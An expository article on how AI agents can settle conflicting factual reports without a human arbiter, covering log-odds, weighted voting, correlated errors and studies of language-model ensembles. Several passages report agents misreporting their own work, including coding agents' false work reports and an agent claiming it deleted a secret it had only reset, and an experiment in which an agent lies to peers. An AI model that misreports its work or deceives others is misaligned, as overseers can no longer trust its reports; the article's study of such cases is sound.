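# How AI agents can settle conflicting reports of fact without a human arbiter

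## What is a factual disagreement between agents, and why is it hard to settle?

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that observes, reports and acts with little or no supervision. When several agents monitor the same machine, network or set of records, they sometimes send incompatible reports, and a decision has to be based on one of those reports before a person can check. Research on how to choose between conflicting reports is scattered across statistics, fault-tolerant computing and aviation, and more recently includes experiments on language models.

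A valve at an unattended pumping station illustrates most of the difficulty. The valve is either open or closed, and the station's history favours neither state. Agent A, which is right about such things 90% of the time, reports that it is closed. Agents B and C, each right 70% of the time, report that it is open. A flow sensor, right 98% of the time when it works, indicates that it is open. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026), a paper on groups of everyday objects that act as agents, leaves a similar case as an open question, in which two objects disagree with high confidence while three agree with low confidence.

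A person could drive out and look at the valve, but the drive takes longer than the decision allows, and a watchman at every valve would cost more than the agents save. There may also be too many conflicts for people to check. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared 55 websites that published the same stock-market figures, which the researchers had expected to be clean. On one day in July 2011, the sites disagreed on 83% of 16,000 items, or about 13,000 conflicts. Even a person nominally in charge doesn't always decide anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic, which was making a case for fewer prompts, grants that most of them probably concern safe, routine commands, but approval at that rate is still weak evidence that users read them.

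### Facts and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disagreement about belief from disagreement about action with the example of two students who are dating. They disagree about whether top grades are harder to get in economics or in philosophy, and about whether to move in together for the summer. Grade records could settle the first disagreement but not the second. Similarly, a better sensor would not help two agents at the pumping station who agree that the valve is closed but disagree about what to do, because one has instructions to save power and the other to keep a reservoir full.

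Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, built this distinction into a shared memory for groups of agents. Suppose one agent records an approval policy from the current policy document and another records the old policy from an outdated note. The program classes this as a credibility conflict, and the better-supported claim supersedes the other. If an agent instead proposes a rollout that overlaps a deployment window the group has already accepted, the program classes it as a coordination conflict, keeps both proposals and reruns the planning. Zhou and colleagues tested only the handling of credibility conflicts. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) goes further on disagreements over values, arguing that in tasks such as content moderation, disagreement may be a stable property of the case, and that pressing the agents to agree would then only hide it.

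Treating facts as preferences leads to wrong conclusions about how to settle disagreements. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to groups of language models, treats each agent's answer as its preference, and concludes that no optimal decision procedure exists. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Tillmann's conclusion doesn't follow for factual reports, because the theorem concerns rankings with no correct answer independent of the voters. A valve has only two states and is in one of them, so anyone can score a procedure by how often it picks the actual state, and some procedures score better than others.

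### Where factual conflicts come from

Factual conflicts have several causes, and a remedy for one is often useless for another.

| Cause | At the pumping station | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, different readings | A takes the log entry "close" for the valve's state; B takes it for a command that the valve never carried out | Reread the entry against the valve's documentation |
| Different data | A has the motor log, B the downstream pressure | Pool the evidence, then judge once |
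| Stale data | A's last reading is an hour old | Compare timestamps and read again |
| Different definitions | A counts a valve as closed below 5% of full flow, B only at zero | Fix one definition |
| Broken instrument | The flow sensor has jammed at its last value | Use an instrument of another kind |
| Dishonest agent | B sends false reports on purpose | Seek evidence that B does not control |

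Li and colleagues traced by hand the causes of conflicts between websites on 25 stock items and 25 flight items. For stocks, 46% of the inconsistency came from sites that meant different things by the same name (a dividend per quarter or per year, for instance), 34% from out-of-date figures and 11% from what looked like plain error. For flights, the corresponding shares were 33%, 11% and 56%. The samples are small and websites are not agents, but the figures suggest that sources often conflict without either being mistaken. A site that gives takeoff as the departure time and a site that gives the moment of leaving the gate can both be right, and choosing between them by track record would mean rejecting a correct report. Even one out-of-date source can cause many conflicts. One stock site had stopped refreshing its figures five weeks earlier, and dropping it raised the share of items with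 a single undisputed value from 17% to 37%.

When agents hold different data, a conflict may go unnoticed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical contradictions in collections of due-diligence documents and had three recent models write reports on the warning signs. Either a single agent did everything, or a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents. With delegation, the system retrieved both figures for 68.7% of the contradictions, up from 50.2%, but flagged only 13.2%, down from 16.2%. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported back, because they passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had found between them. Delegation helped when one worker had read both figures, with the system flagging 34.2% of those contradictions, against 22.5% for a single agent on the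 same cases. It hurt when the figures had gone to different workers, with 10.0% flagged against 18.9%. The arbiter, meaning whoever or whatever makes the final decision on which report to act on, therefore needs the workers' original claims as well as their summaries.

A single liar can make a group much less likely to find the truth when each member knows only part of it. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) divided the history of an object's movements among five agents so that no agent could work out its final location alone, but the right three could together. When all five were honest, most of them reached the true location in 72.50% of runs. When an agent that had seen the last move lied about it, the figure for the other four was 14.17%.

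Agents also send false reports with no evident aim to deceive. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 of coding agents' reports on their own work against the logs of that work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one incident in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent reported that it had deleted a secret when it had only reset the email account, and the data remained recoverable. Whether such a report is a lie or a mistake, it needs to be checked against something the reporting agent did not write, though an agent that is lying may also adapt to a check it knows about.

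An arbiter can settle conflicts better by matching the remedy to the cause, provided it can identify the cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorted the search results for 458 queries by type of conflict and gave each type a response: combine compatible answers, present contested opinions neutrally, prefer the newest source where the answer has changed, and disregard a source that is wrong. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a model the correct type raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points. But even the best model in that trial, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the type correctly for only 70.0% of 406 queries. An arbiter that chose its remedy by cause would go wrong on nearly a third of such cases, so it also needs a way to weigh reports when it cannot tell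 why they differ.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is easiest to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is 2.20 and 10% is −2.20. On that scale the rule is an addition:

log-odds after the report = log-odds before + ln [ P(report if open) / P(report if closed) ]

If an agent is right with probability p whichever state the valve is in, its report moves the total by ln(p/(1−p)) towards the state it names. At the pumping station, the total starts at 0. Agent A's "closed" contributes −2.20, and B and C's "open" contributes 0.85 each. Without the sensor, A's more reliable report slightly outweighs the other two combined, and the total is −0.50, which converts to a 38% probability that the valve is open.

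The addition is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that once the valve's actual state is fixed, an error by B makes an error by C no more likely. B and C can still agree often, because both are tracking the same valve. Two independent agents that are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. But B and C might both be wrong in 20% of cases, perhaps because they run on the same base model, the trained model underneath an agent. Each is then wrong alone in 10% of cases, and both are right in 60%. When both report "open", that pair of reports is only 0.60/0.20 = 3 times as likely if the valve is open as if it is closed. The pair adds ln 3 = 1.10, where independent reports would have added 1.69, so the probability of "open" is 25% instead of 38%. If C copies B, the probability is 21%.

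Correlated errors are mistakes that fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and they reduce accuracy in practice. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight websites that appeared to share their data. When they removed all but one site from each group, the most common value was correct for 92.7% of items, up from 86.4%.

The sum also depends on the 90% and the 70%, which an arbiter may have to take from the agents' own statements of confidence. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims it makes at 90% should be true. Suppose A's 90% is its own estimate, and only 75% of the claims it makes at that confidence are true. Its report should then get a weight of 1.10, half the weight of a well-calibrated 90%, and the conclusion reverses to a 64% probability that the valve is open. Khatri and colleagues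 tested eleven models designed to return probabilities. The average difference between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.031 in the best model to 0.188 in the worst, and seven of the eleven were overconfident.

Discrimination differs from calibration: it is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Take two agents that are each right in 70 cases out of 100. The first states 70% confidence every time. The second states 90% in fifty cases, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% in the other fifty, of which it gets 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first agent's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of its reports to doubt. A standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first agent scores 0.50 and the second 0.74. Good discrimination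 is useful even to an arbiter that cannot trust the absolute confidence numbers. When Khatri and colleagues passed the quarter of queries on which each small model was least confident to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight of the eleven combinations were statistically level with Gemini alone, at 25–37% of its cost.

### Agreement is not truth

A group of agents can agree perfectly and still be wrong, even when a protocol guarantees agreement. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) posed the Byzantine Generals Problem, in which a commander sends an order to lieutenants and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent. It doesn't have to ensure that the order is wise. If agent A honestly but mistakenly reports "closed", a flawless protocol of this kind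 delivers "closed" to every honest agent at the station. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents could agree on a number when it didn't matter which one they chose, and found that even this was unreliable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term false consensus for a group that comes to share, and to reinforce, an incorrect conclusion. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, proposes a mechanism for this. He measured how eight small models revised their belief in a claim after hearing from a peer, then applied the measured rules to simulated populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the population ended up confident in false claims however its members were connected. A slight tendency to agree is enough to cause this. If each round of exchanges raises the average belief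 by 0.01, a group that starts out 30% convinced of a falsehood is certain of it after 70 rounds, and a more sceptical group takes longer. The result shows one way groups can go wrong, but it doesn't establish how often today's agents do, because the populations were simulated and the models had at most nine billion parameters.

Tillmann found that most existing systems of language-model agents settle on an answer by majority vote, a judge or consensus. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) found weighted votes in only 5.2% of 97 debate designs. The full range of methods is wider and falls into five families. Counting takes the answer that the most agents report. Weighting counts some reports more than others, according to the agents' track records or confidence. In discussion, agents read one another's reports and reasons, and may revise their own, before the system settles on an answer.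 Measurement takes a new reading of the disputed fact. Escalation passes an unsettled conflict to a further step, such as consulting another model or entering a safe state, which is a restricted mode of operation that does little harm whichever report is true.

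## Should every report count equally?

Counting, the simplest of the five methods, treats every report equally. The main argument for it is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Every voter must have the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, and voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right grows with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

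If three independent agents are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such agents, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and with eleven, 98.8%. When each agent is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. For example, if three independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 35.2% of cases.

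The agents at the pumping station are all better than chance, but they aren't equally accurate. Agent A and at least one of the others are right in 81.9% of cases, and B and C are right without A in another 4.9%. The majority is therefore right in 86.8% of cases, while A alone is right in 90%, so the station would do better to ignore B and C than to give each of them a full vote.

Independence is often the harder condition to meet. Agents that never see one another's reports can still make the same mistakes because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common causes such as shared evidence affect them all. A wrong entry in the motor log would mislead every agent that reads it, and agents on the same base model may misread a correct entry in the same way.

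### Weighting votes by track record

Majority voting and following A give different answers only when B and C both contradict A, so the whole difference between 86.8% and 90% comes from those cases. A is right and the other two are wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1% of all cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%. Majority voting is wrong in the first group and right in the second, so its overall accuracy is 3.2 percentage points lower than A's. The present conflict is one of these cases, so "closed" is right with probability 8.1/(8.1 + 4.9) = 62%, in line with the earlier log-odds sum.

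The same comparison gives the best rule for any group, which is to choose the state that makes the group's pattern of reports more likely. A rule's accuracy is the sum, over all possible patterns, of the probability that the pattern occurs and the rule's choice is true. With even prior odds, this rule makes every term in that sum as large as possible, so no other rule can be right more often. If the reports are independent given the truth, the sign of the log-odds sum shows which state to choose.

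The best rule is therefore a vote that weights each agent by the log-odds that it is right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied this problem for groups whose members differ in ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) credit them when stating the theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. At the station, A's weight of 2.20 is greater than the combined weight of B and C, 1.69, so "closed" wins.

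With these weights, A decides every case, whatever the other two report. Together they could outvote A if each were right more than 75% of the time, since at 75% each has a weight of ln 3, and two such weights equal A's ln 9. If both were right 80% of the time, a simple majority vote would be the best rule and would be right 92.8% of the time.

Weaker members can be useful even when they rarely decide the outcome. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. The best member alone is right in 90.0% of cases, a simple majority in 87.7% and a weighted vote in 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The example doesn't show how often groups have such a useful mix of abilities. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993)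 compared following the best expert with taking a simple majority, under assumed distributions of ability, and found that the expert rule was far more likely to be optimal, especially in large panels.

Each weight depends only on the agent's own accuracy, so an operator can add or drop an agent without recalculating the other weights. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its "open" counts as evidence for "closed".

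The accuracies have to be estimated, and small errors in the estimates can reverse a decision. "Closed" wins only if A's true accuracy is above 84.5%, the point at which A's weight equals 1.69. Suppose the station has only 20 past reports from A, 18 of them correct. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% would do at least that well about one time in five.

The weights also assume that errors are independent. When they aren't, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs so that errors are linked only within a bloc. An arbiter then finds the best rule inside each bloc and treats the bloc as a single voter. If B and C share errors, this gives them the reduced joint weight of 1.10 worked out earlier.

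Some forms of dependence even make agreement evidence of error. In another of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and each of the other two is right 90% of the time, so a unanimous vote is always wrong. A rule that follows two-to-one majorities but reverses unanimous votes is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for majority voting.

Dependence also affects which agents to choose. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if models made independent errors, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate ones. A weaker but different model can be the better addition only when errors are correlated.

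### More than two possible answers

Many disputes have more than two possible answers, such as which of six pumps has failed. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for this case, a rule they call Optimal Weight. An agent that is right with probability x when choosing among K answers gets the weight

w = ln [ (K − 1) x / (1 − x) ].

With K = 2 the weight is the ordinary log-odds. With more answers every weight grows by ln(K − 1), because an agent that errs has K − 1 wrong answers to choose from, and two independent agents are less likely to choose the same one. Any agent that beats random guessing gets a positive weight, so 40% accuracy is useful when there are four answers.

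Adding a possible answer can reverse a result. Suppose the station's valve can also stick half-open, and all three states are equally likely beforehand. A's weight becomes ln 18 = 2.89, while B and C get 1.54 each, or 3.08 together. "Open" now wins, with a probability of 53%, although every agent is as accurate as before. Ai and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated four independent agents with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Simple majority voting was right on 85.13% of questions with two answers and 95.54% of questions with ten.

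The extra weight is justified only if models that are wrong tend to choose different wrong answers. Ai and colleagues shuffle the order of the answers, which spreads each model's errors evenly over the labels A to D. But two models can still choose the same plausible wrong answer to a question, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

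So far the aim has been to be right as often as possible, which makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the station must decide whether to start a pump. Starting it against a closed valve may damage it, while leaving it off when the valve is open means the reservoir gets less water for a few hours. Let the mistaken start be c times as bad as the mistaken wait. The expected loss is then c × P(closed) from starting and P(open) from waiting, so starting is better when the log-odds of "open" exceed ln c.

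With c = 10, the threshold is 2.30, or a 91% probability that the valve is open. If all three agents report "open", the total is 3.89 and the pump can start. If A and B report "open" but C reports "closed", the total is 2.20, which is just too low. When a mistaken start is ten times as bad as a mistaken wait, the weighted vote must therefore be unanimous for the pump to start. If instead a mistaken wait were twice as bad as a mistaken start, the threshold would be −0.69. The actual reports total −0.50, so they would justify starting the pump even though the valve is probably closed.

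If one answer is more likely than the other before any reports arrive, those prior odds go into the same sum. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, work out the best special majority (such as two thirds) from the prior bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* includes the decision maker's preferences and sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a qualified majority.

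People usually state special majorities as proportions, which is a mistake if the aim is to find the truth. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, considers equally competent, independent voters and a prior probability r that a claim is true. If m more voters support the claim than oppose it, the probability that it is true is

r pᵐ / [ r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ ].

The formula doesn't include the size of the group. With even prior odds and agents that are right 70% of the time, a two-thirds majority of 2 to 1 has a 70% probability of being right, but one of 20 to 10 has a 99.98% probability. Reaching a threshold of ln 10 takes a lead of three votes when agents are 70% accurate, two votes at 80% and six at 60%.

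List concludes that a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the lead is 14 instead of 12. But if 1,000 independent voters were each right 70% of the time, about 700 would be on the correct side, and 507 is 13 standard deviations below that. Anyone who saw such a vote should therefore doubt those assumptions before trusting the margin.

List shows that the vote margin alone is not enough to weigh the evidence when voters recognise one state better than the other. If agents correctly report a closed valve 95% of the time but an open one only 60% of the time, a report of "open" has a weight of ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48, and a report of "closed" only ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.87. One agent reporting "open" therefore outweighs two reporting "closed". An arbiter that keeps a single accuracy figure for each agent cannot account for this, so it helps to record how often each agent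 is right in each state.

### Majorities on linked claims

Agents often report on several claims that constrain one another. Suppose that water flows at the station if and only if the valve is open and the pump is running, and that each agent reports on all three claims.

| | Valve open? | Pump running? | Water flowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | no | yes | no |
| Agent B | yes | yes | yes |
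| Agent C | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's reports are consistent, but the majority answers together describe an impossible station, with an open valve, a running pump and no flow. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A program that fills in a shared record by voting on each field separately can produce this result even when no agent has made a logical error.

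One solution is to vote only on the valve and the pump, and deduce the flow from the results. Another is to vote only on the flow. The two methods can give different answers, and they make different errors. Suppose three independent agents each judge the valve and the pump correctly 80% of the time, and deduce the flow from those judgements. When water is flowing, voting on the valve and the pump gives the right conclusion in 80.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% for voting on the flow. When the valve is closed and the pump is running, voting on the flow is slightly more accurate, at 93.1% compared with 90.7%.

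Belief merging, a family of methods from logic and database research, compares whole states instead of single claims. A common version lists every state that the constraints allow, counts how many of the agents' claims each state contradicts, and picks the state with the fewest contradictions. Here the constraints allow four states. Those reported by A, B and C each contradict four claims, and the fourth (closed, stopped, no flow) contradicts five. Merging rules out the impossible state but leaves a three-way tie.

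Log-odds weights break the tie. If a state is penalized 2.20 for each of A's claims it contradicts and 0.85 for each of B's or C's, the total penalty is 3.39 for A's state, 5.59 for the state no agent reported, and 6.09 each for B's and C's states. The state with the lowest penalty is chosen, so the merged result is a closed valve, a running pump and no flow. This version of merging counts the flow claim as separate evidence even if an agent only deduced it from its valve and pump claims. An arbiter can avoid this double counting by calculating probabilities from the valve and pump claims alone. If the valve and pump are independent and every state is equally likely beforehand, the valve is open with probability 38%, the pump is running with probability 90%, and water is flowing with probability 34%.

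### Estimating track records without known answers

All these weights depend on the agents' accuracies, but an unattended system may seldom learn which agent was right. Patterns of agreement can partly make up for this. When two independent agents choose between two answers, they agree if both are right or both are wrong. At the station, A agrees with B in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases, and with C equally often, while B and C agree in 58%. For each pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two agents' values of 2p − 1, where p is an agent's accuracy. The three pairs give three equations, which can be solved for the three accuracies. Provided the agents are better than chance, the solution is 90%, 70% and 70%, and nobody has to check a valve to find it.

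Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979 for observers, such as doctors, whose error rates are unknown. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each observer gives each answer for each true state, uses those rates to recompute the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Because it estimates separate error rates for each state, the method can handle an observer that recognises closed valves well but open ones poorly.

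Shared errors can badly distort the results of any method of this kind. Suppose again that B and C are both wrong in 20% of cases and both right in 60%, so that they agree in 80%, while A's errors are independent of theirs. Solving the same three equations gives an accuracy of 71% for A and 89% for B and C, because the method counts B and C's shared errors as evidence that they are accurate. It would put the probability that the valve is open at 96%, when the correct figure is 25%.

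The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, asks each voter to predict how the others will vote, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the votes to be yes. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they know the mistake is common and expect 80% of the votes to be yes. On average, voters predict that "no" will get 8% of the votes. It actually gets 20%, so the rule picks it. For this to work, some voters must know the truth and foresee that most of the others won't.

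Ai and colleagues adapt the rule to language models without asking for predictions. They use many earlier questions to estimate how often a model gives each answer, given another model's answer, and treat those frequencies as the predictions. They argue that the rule then tends to do worse than a plain majority. In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two answers. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is split two against two. The perfect models' votes are easy to predict from each other, so the correct answer gets 2 votes when 2.33 were predicted, and the rule rejects it.

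Their alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, computes the prediction that would have followed if every other model had given a different answer. In the same example, the predicted number of votes for the correct answer falls to 1.67, and the rule selects that answer. Across all possible votes in this example, the inverse rule is always right, majority voting with random tie-breaking is right in 87.5% of cases, and the original rule is right in 75%. Ai and colleagues prove that the three rules rank in this order for independent voters at least as accurate as chance, when ranked by the correct answer's average lead rather than by how often it wins. The inverse rule gives more credit to models whose answers are predictable from one another, so it too can count shared errors as skill.

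### Tests on language models

Ai and colleagues tested these rules on eight models released by early 2025, a stronger and a weaker one from each of four families. The models answered 109,820 four-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU. They also judged which of two responses to a request was better, for 56,380 pairs from the dataset UltraFeedback. Finally, they used 11,785 records from ARMMAN, a charity that sends health messages by phone to mothers in India, to predict whether a mother would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the four stronger models voted. The researchers based the log-odds weights on accuracies they estimated without using the correct answers.

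| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25 | 88.26 | 84.60 |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.26 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| Dawid and Skene | 73.08 | 90.10 | 85.49 |
| Estimated log-odds weights | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |

The estimated weights beat a simple majority on all three tasks, but not by much. On UltraFeedback, they corrected 2,545 of the majority's mistakes but introduced 1,727 new ones. On MMLU, the only task that asks for established facts, the best single model beat every rule, as A does at the pumping station. Ai and colleagues leave that model out of their comparison because picking it requires the correct answers. An operator who has a reliable record could use it to pick the best model.

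Taking one model from each family gives 16 possible ensembles, each tested on three tasks. One version of the estimated weights beat the majority in 47 of these 48 comparisons. The original surprisingly popular rule beat the majority in 15 of the 16 ensembles on UltraFeedback, but in only four on ARMMAN and none on MMLU.

The largest gain in the study, 14.20 percentage points over a majority vote, is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from an ARMMAN ensemble on which the weighted vote scored 84.30%, but the score was exactly the same on all four ensembles that contained both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, which suggests that one model's weight determined every answer. Weights based on a second estimate of accuracy, which marks each model against the inverse rule's answers, scored only 68.53% on the ensemble with the largest gain, below the majority's 70.10%. The two estimates agreed closely in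 most other cases, but an operator without correct answers couldn't have told which to trust here.

Adding voters didn't help either. When all eight models voted, the simple majority's accuracy fell from 72.21% to 70.23% on UltraFeedback, from 89.32% to 87.19% on MMLU and from 85.24% to 84.40% on ARMMAN. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Condorcet's conclusion that larger groups do better can fail when the added members are less competent.

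Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about voting. None of the five methods they tried was reliably better than a single answer from a single model. The methods were a simple majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence or by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. The researchers drew 25 answers to each question from each of five open models with between 4 and 235 billion parameters, which gave up to 125 votes a question. Every question had two possible answers. There were 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 each on reading comprehension (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense) and events after the models' training data ended.

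The two results are compatible, partly because they concern different rules. Ai and colleagues got their gains by weighting each model by its known or estimated track record, which none of the five rules in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study does. The baselines also differ, since Ai and colleagues mostly compare a rule with a majority vote, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compare it with not voting at all.

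Most of the 125 votes were also repetitions. Weights can't improve a vote among samples from one model, since they all have the same accuracy, and the majority answer is usually just the one the model gives most often. If a model is right 90% of the time on 70% of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, a single answer is right 69% of the time. With 25 samples, the majority is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy is about 70%, only one percentage point higher than that of a single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem for this situation, in which voters share circumstances that sometimes mislead them all. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

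Condorcet's condition that each voter be right more than half the time explains much of the rest. On the forecasting questions the models were right between 49.3% and 52.6% of the time, so voting could improve their accuracy very little. On Humanity's Last Exam they were right only 10.1% to 28.2% of the time, and voting tends to make that worse. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had got wrong, so accuracy below chance on its yes/no questions partly reflects that selection.

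The formula for K answers suggests that two-answer questions are less favourable to voting than questions with more answers, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable setting. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, found that repeated samples were useful on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten answers. They drew 128 samples per question from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and split them into 16 groups of eight. The best group was right on 35.8% of 12,032 questions, and a majority vote of the groups was right on 40.7%. Another rule was right on 42.2%. Under that rule, each group kept more of its vote the more its own samples agreed, and passed the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. No rule for choosing among the groups' answers could have exceeded 44.7%,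 because no group had the right answer to the remaining questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested too few questions to rule out small gains from voting. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around an accuracy figure is nearly 20 percentage points wide, while the gains that Ai and colleagues measured with the four stronger models were about one point. On BoolQ, taking the majority of 25 samples raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but the interval runs from 72% to 88%, so the true improvement could be large or zero. On Com2Sense, oddly, one model's single answers were right 65.0% of the time but its majority answers only 41.2%. That is possible only if the samples were fairly evenly divided on many of the questions that the majority got wrong. Yet raising the randomness of the sampling changed the majority answer in just 1.5% of cases on this test, which would be unlikely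 if many votes were close. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do not explain the gap, and their results are weak evidence against voting.

Even the better rules often fail when several models make the same mistake. Ai and colleagues selected the 13,886 MMLU questions, about one in eight, on which at least two of the four stronger models chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote was right on 17.23% of them, and using the estimated weights raised that to 24.79%.

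## How often do agents make the same mistake?

Engineers dealt with shared errors long before language models, when using a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system acts on the majority's output. The case for the technique assumes that the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, at least two should fail together on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment to test that assumption.

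Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem still make mistakes in the same parts of it, and the students did name much the same parts as the most difficult.

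In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and programs shared failures even when different agents had written them in different languages. Variety in the code is therefore weak evidence of independence. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), research on model-written programs has measured how much the programs differ, but not whether they fail independently.

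Voting still cut the failure rate by about two thirds. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. If the programs' errors had been independent, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. A group of three can fail only if at least two of its members do, so the average of 131 also implies that at least 18 of the 48 programs failed together on some inputs.

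### Two measures of shared error

One common measure converts a group of agents into an equivalent number of independent ones. Score each report 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the ordinary correlation between two agents' scores. If N equally accurate agents all have the same ρ with one another, their average score varies from case to case as much as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

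independent agents. This is the effective number of votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes with ρ = 0.3, which are worth 2.6. Adding more agents can never raise the number above 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case.

In the earlier pumping station example, B and C are both wrong in 20% of cases, rather than the 9% expected if their errors were independent. Their correlation is (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.52, so together they count as 1.3 votes. This fits their joint weight of 1.10, which is about 1.3 times the 0.85 for a single report.

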